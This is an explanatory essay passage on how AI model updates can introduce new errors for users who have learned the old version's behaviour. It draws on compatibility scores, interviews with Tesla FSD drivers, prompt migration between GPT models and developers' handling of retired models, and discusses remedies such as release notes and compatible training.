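The payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose Marvin originally makes errors on 20% of the objects, and the incompatible update fixes all of those but introduces errors on another 15% that Marvin used to get right.

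| Situation | Suggestions accepted, per 100 objects | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update, worker knows the errors | 80 right | $3.20 |
| Compatible update, worker follows the old rule | 80 right | $3.20 |
| Incompatible update, worker follows the old rule | 65 right, 15 wrong | $0.20 |
| Either update, worker has learned the new errors | 85 right | $3.40 |

A worker who ignores a compatible update loses nothing. After the incompatible update, the worker loses 3 cents per object until they change their rule, and then gains 0.2 cents per object. The worker must therefore handle 15 objects under the new rule to recover the loss from each object handled under the old one. This is an extreme case, since real updates keep many old errors and workers notice losses gradually.

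### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure an update by its compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Srivastava and colleagues call the same quantity backward trust compatibility.

Bansal and colleagues also call an update "locally compatible" with an individual user if it adds no errors in the cases where that user trusts the system. A doctor who has always double-checked the software on elderly patients is protected from new errors on those patients, unlike a colleague who has stopped checking. Developers with thousands of users can't track when each one trusts the system, so in practice they have to use the overall score.

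To see how compatible ordinary updates are, Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples, then new versions on 5,000, to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The new versions were better in every case, but their compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. The lowest score came from a simple classifier for hospital deaths. It had become better at ranking patients by risk, so some of its new errors may come from a shift in the cut-off between predicting death and survival. Also, few real products would start from a model trained on 200 examples.

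They then added a penalty for new errors to the training:

- total loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on the examples the old version got right

A larger λ gives a more compatible update. The first gains in compatibility lowered accuracy only slightly, but high compatibility could lower it substantially, as in the later experiments with training methods that reduce flips.

### Drivers who test every release

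People who supervise a car's driving software are in much the same position as the workers in the game, but with more at stake. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers between February and June 2022. Of these, 82% had FSD Beta and the rest had only Autopilot, Tesla's more mature highway system.

Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) used the same interviews in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* and found that new releases were one of the reasons. One driver tried each update on the same stretches of road. If it did something really bad there a few times, he or she gave up on that release and tried again with the next. Another stopped using the system altogether after a bad update. These drivers treated what they knew about the car as valid for one release only, which is sensible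 but takes a lot of work.

Some drivers described behaviour that had got worse. After Tesla stopped using radar and relied on cameras alone, one driver experienced so much phantom braking (sudden braking for no visible reason) that they used the system only with nobody else around. Others disliked the end of rolling stops, a change that NHTSA regarded as a safety correction. One complained that the car now sat at stop signs for too long, and used FSD Beta less as a result.

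Trust built up over time can be the bigger danger. Nordhoff and colleagues counted 22 drivers who relied on Autopilot too much, in part because it had worked well in the past. If an update introduces a new error, a driver who has stopped watching the road will be slow to notice it.

*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) reports on interviews held in 2024 with 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). One said that after each update "you had to restart each trust again". Another had noticed less phantom braking in recent versions. A third said that the car would drive through a familiar junction the same way 98 times out of 100 and then do something different. Because of this variation, a driver who sees a strange manoeuvre after an update can't tell whether the update caused it.

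When asked where they got their information, ten of the 17 drivers named YouTube, one named only X, and six gave other sources or their own experience. Several had learned about problems such as phantom braking from other owners before experiencing them. It is unclear how many also read Tesla's release notes. Both groups of drivers came largely from online Tesla communities, and 30% of those in the larger study were engineers, so ordinary owners probably test new releases less than these drivers did.

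For her 2024 dissertation at the University of Iowa, *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, Jimin Kim directly studied how well drivers understood updated driver-assistance systems. Features shared with the old system helped drivers understand the new one, while inconsistencies made it harder. Trying out a new collision-warning system made drivers more confident in their understanding but didn't improve it. Trying out a system that helps control the car did improve understanding. One possible reason is that steering assistance operates continuously, whereas a collision warning may not sound for months.

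### Prompts written for a model that is gone

A prompt can also reflect what developers have learned about a model's behavior. They add instructions where the model goes wrong and omit them where it gets things right without them, so an unchanged prompt can stop working when a new model behaves differently.

Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *Prompt Migration*. Their company, Tursio, sells software that turns plain-language questions into database queries. Tursio had adjusted its prompts until GPT-4-32k passed every test in its suite. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview 97.3%. The newer models sometimes treated a column called "TIMES_LATE" as a date or time, and GPT-4.1 failed to sort results when a question asked about a trend "over time". GPT-4.5-preview also added messages that Tursio's software couldn't read.

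GPT-4.1 failed partly because it was better at following instructions. OpenAI warned in its guide to the model that it follows them more closely and infers fewer unstated rules, so older prompts might not work. Tursio's old prompt for extracting search filters was a few short sentences plus examples. The new one specifies the output format, what to infer and what to return if there is no filter. With new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed all the tests.

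Neither 100% score means much by itself, because Tursio had tuned the old prompts to the old model and then revised them for the new one until the failures were gone. The test suite could therefore show negative flips but hardly any positive ones, and GPT-4.1 may have answered many untested questions better. Still, a 2% loss matters, because a service that handles 5,000 queries a day would have 100 more failures daily.

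Such migrations happen regularly. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with more than a dozen products built on language models, which has to replace a retired model roughly every 12 months. The company can't judge a candidate fairly using a prompt written for the old model, so it has to rewrite prompts before it can tell which model is best.

Many developers don't seem to check a new model when they switch to it. In *When the Model Retires*, Hyungjin Kim (2026) collected changes that open-source projects made when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. Only 4.5% of the developers' descriptions mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, and 8% of the changes modified a prompt. Some projects may have run tests without mentioning them, but most of the changes simply replaced one model name with another.

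Outright failures can also be hard to see. In about 8% of genuine migrations, the software had hidden the error returned when it called a retired model. One such program, which identified dog breeds, answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A user who had learned which breeds the old model confused could no longer use that knowledge, and might have taken a while to realise why.

### Do people adapt quickly enough?

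In the game, performance fell after the incompatible update and settled again within the remaining 75 objects. This partly supports the view that users soon learn the new errors and then benefit from a better system for as long as it lasts.

But errors were easy to learn in the game. Marvin still made about 11 in those 75 objects, and workers saw the consequence of each one immediately. The doctor may wait up to 30 days to learn whether a patient comes back. Suppose a new driving error occurs at one junction in 1,000, the driver passes 20 junctions a day, and the next release arrives after six weeks. About 43% of drivers would never meet the error before the software changed again, so they could not learn from experience to expect it.

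People may also be slow to lose trust. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a study of how people judge updated AI agents, cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. It also cites research on automation bias, which found that people tend to assume an update is an improvement. Both findings fit the game's result.

Few studies measure how long adaptation takes, and the interviews with Tesla drivers didn't measure it. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) followed 14 drivers for a month in *Finding windows of opportunity*, but these drivers were new to Autopilot and learning its safeguards for the first time.

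Hyungjin Kim found 85 software projects that had gone through at least two retirements. They were no more likely to switch in time later (73% were late both times), but the typical switch came 22 days after the shutdown instead of 45. Practice seems to make the repair faster without making anyone start earlier.

### Notes, old versions and compatible updates

The easiest remedy is a release note that lists where the new version is worse. If the note said "more errors on patients over 75" instead of just "improved accuracy", the doctor could start checking those cases the same day. A developer who compares the two versions on stored cases can write such a note by listing the groups with the most negative flips. The note can't include errors the developer hasn't found, such as Waymo's school bus fault, which was still undiscovered when the release went out.

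A note that only announces an update is of doubtful value. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites a finding by Pareek and colleagues that even such a note can help restore trust after a failure, but restored trust is good for the user only if the new version is reliable enough to justify it.

Notes also have to reach the right person. Several developers in Hyungjin Kim's sample learned that a model had been withdrawn when their requests failed. The provider's email goes to whoever created the account, who may be a contractor, so Kim suggests putting the warning in the model service's replies, where the running software can detect it.

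People who can stay on the old version have time to test the new one, but only until the old one is shut down. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and as little as two weeks for previews, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Hyungjin Kim estimates that 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and about 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Longer notice probably helps, but leaving the OpenAI service also meant rewriting code, which may have made developers plan ahead. A late migration didn't always mean that something had broken, since some projects had already stopped using the model or were only tidying up.

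Staying on the old version also means keeping its faults, which is a poor choice when the update fixes something dangerous, and robotaxi passengers can't choose which version they ride with.

A compatible update protects people who never read release notes or test anything, which is probably most users. It gives up some accuracy, and the overall score may still not reflect new errors in the cases a given user relies on. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore fits the penalty for new errors to the individual user. This improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility on average, but the improvement varied widely between users, and the developer has to maintain more than one version of the model.

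Compatibility is also the wrong goal when the developer intends to change the system's behavior. If a car used to roll through stop signs at empty junctions and an update makes it stop, the driver needs to be told before reaching the first one.
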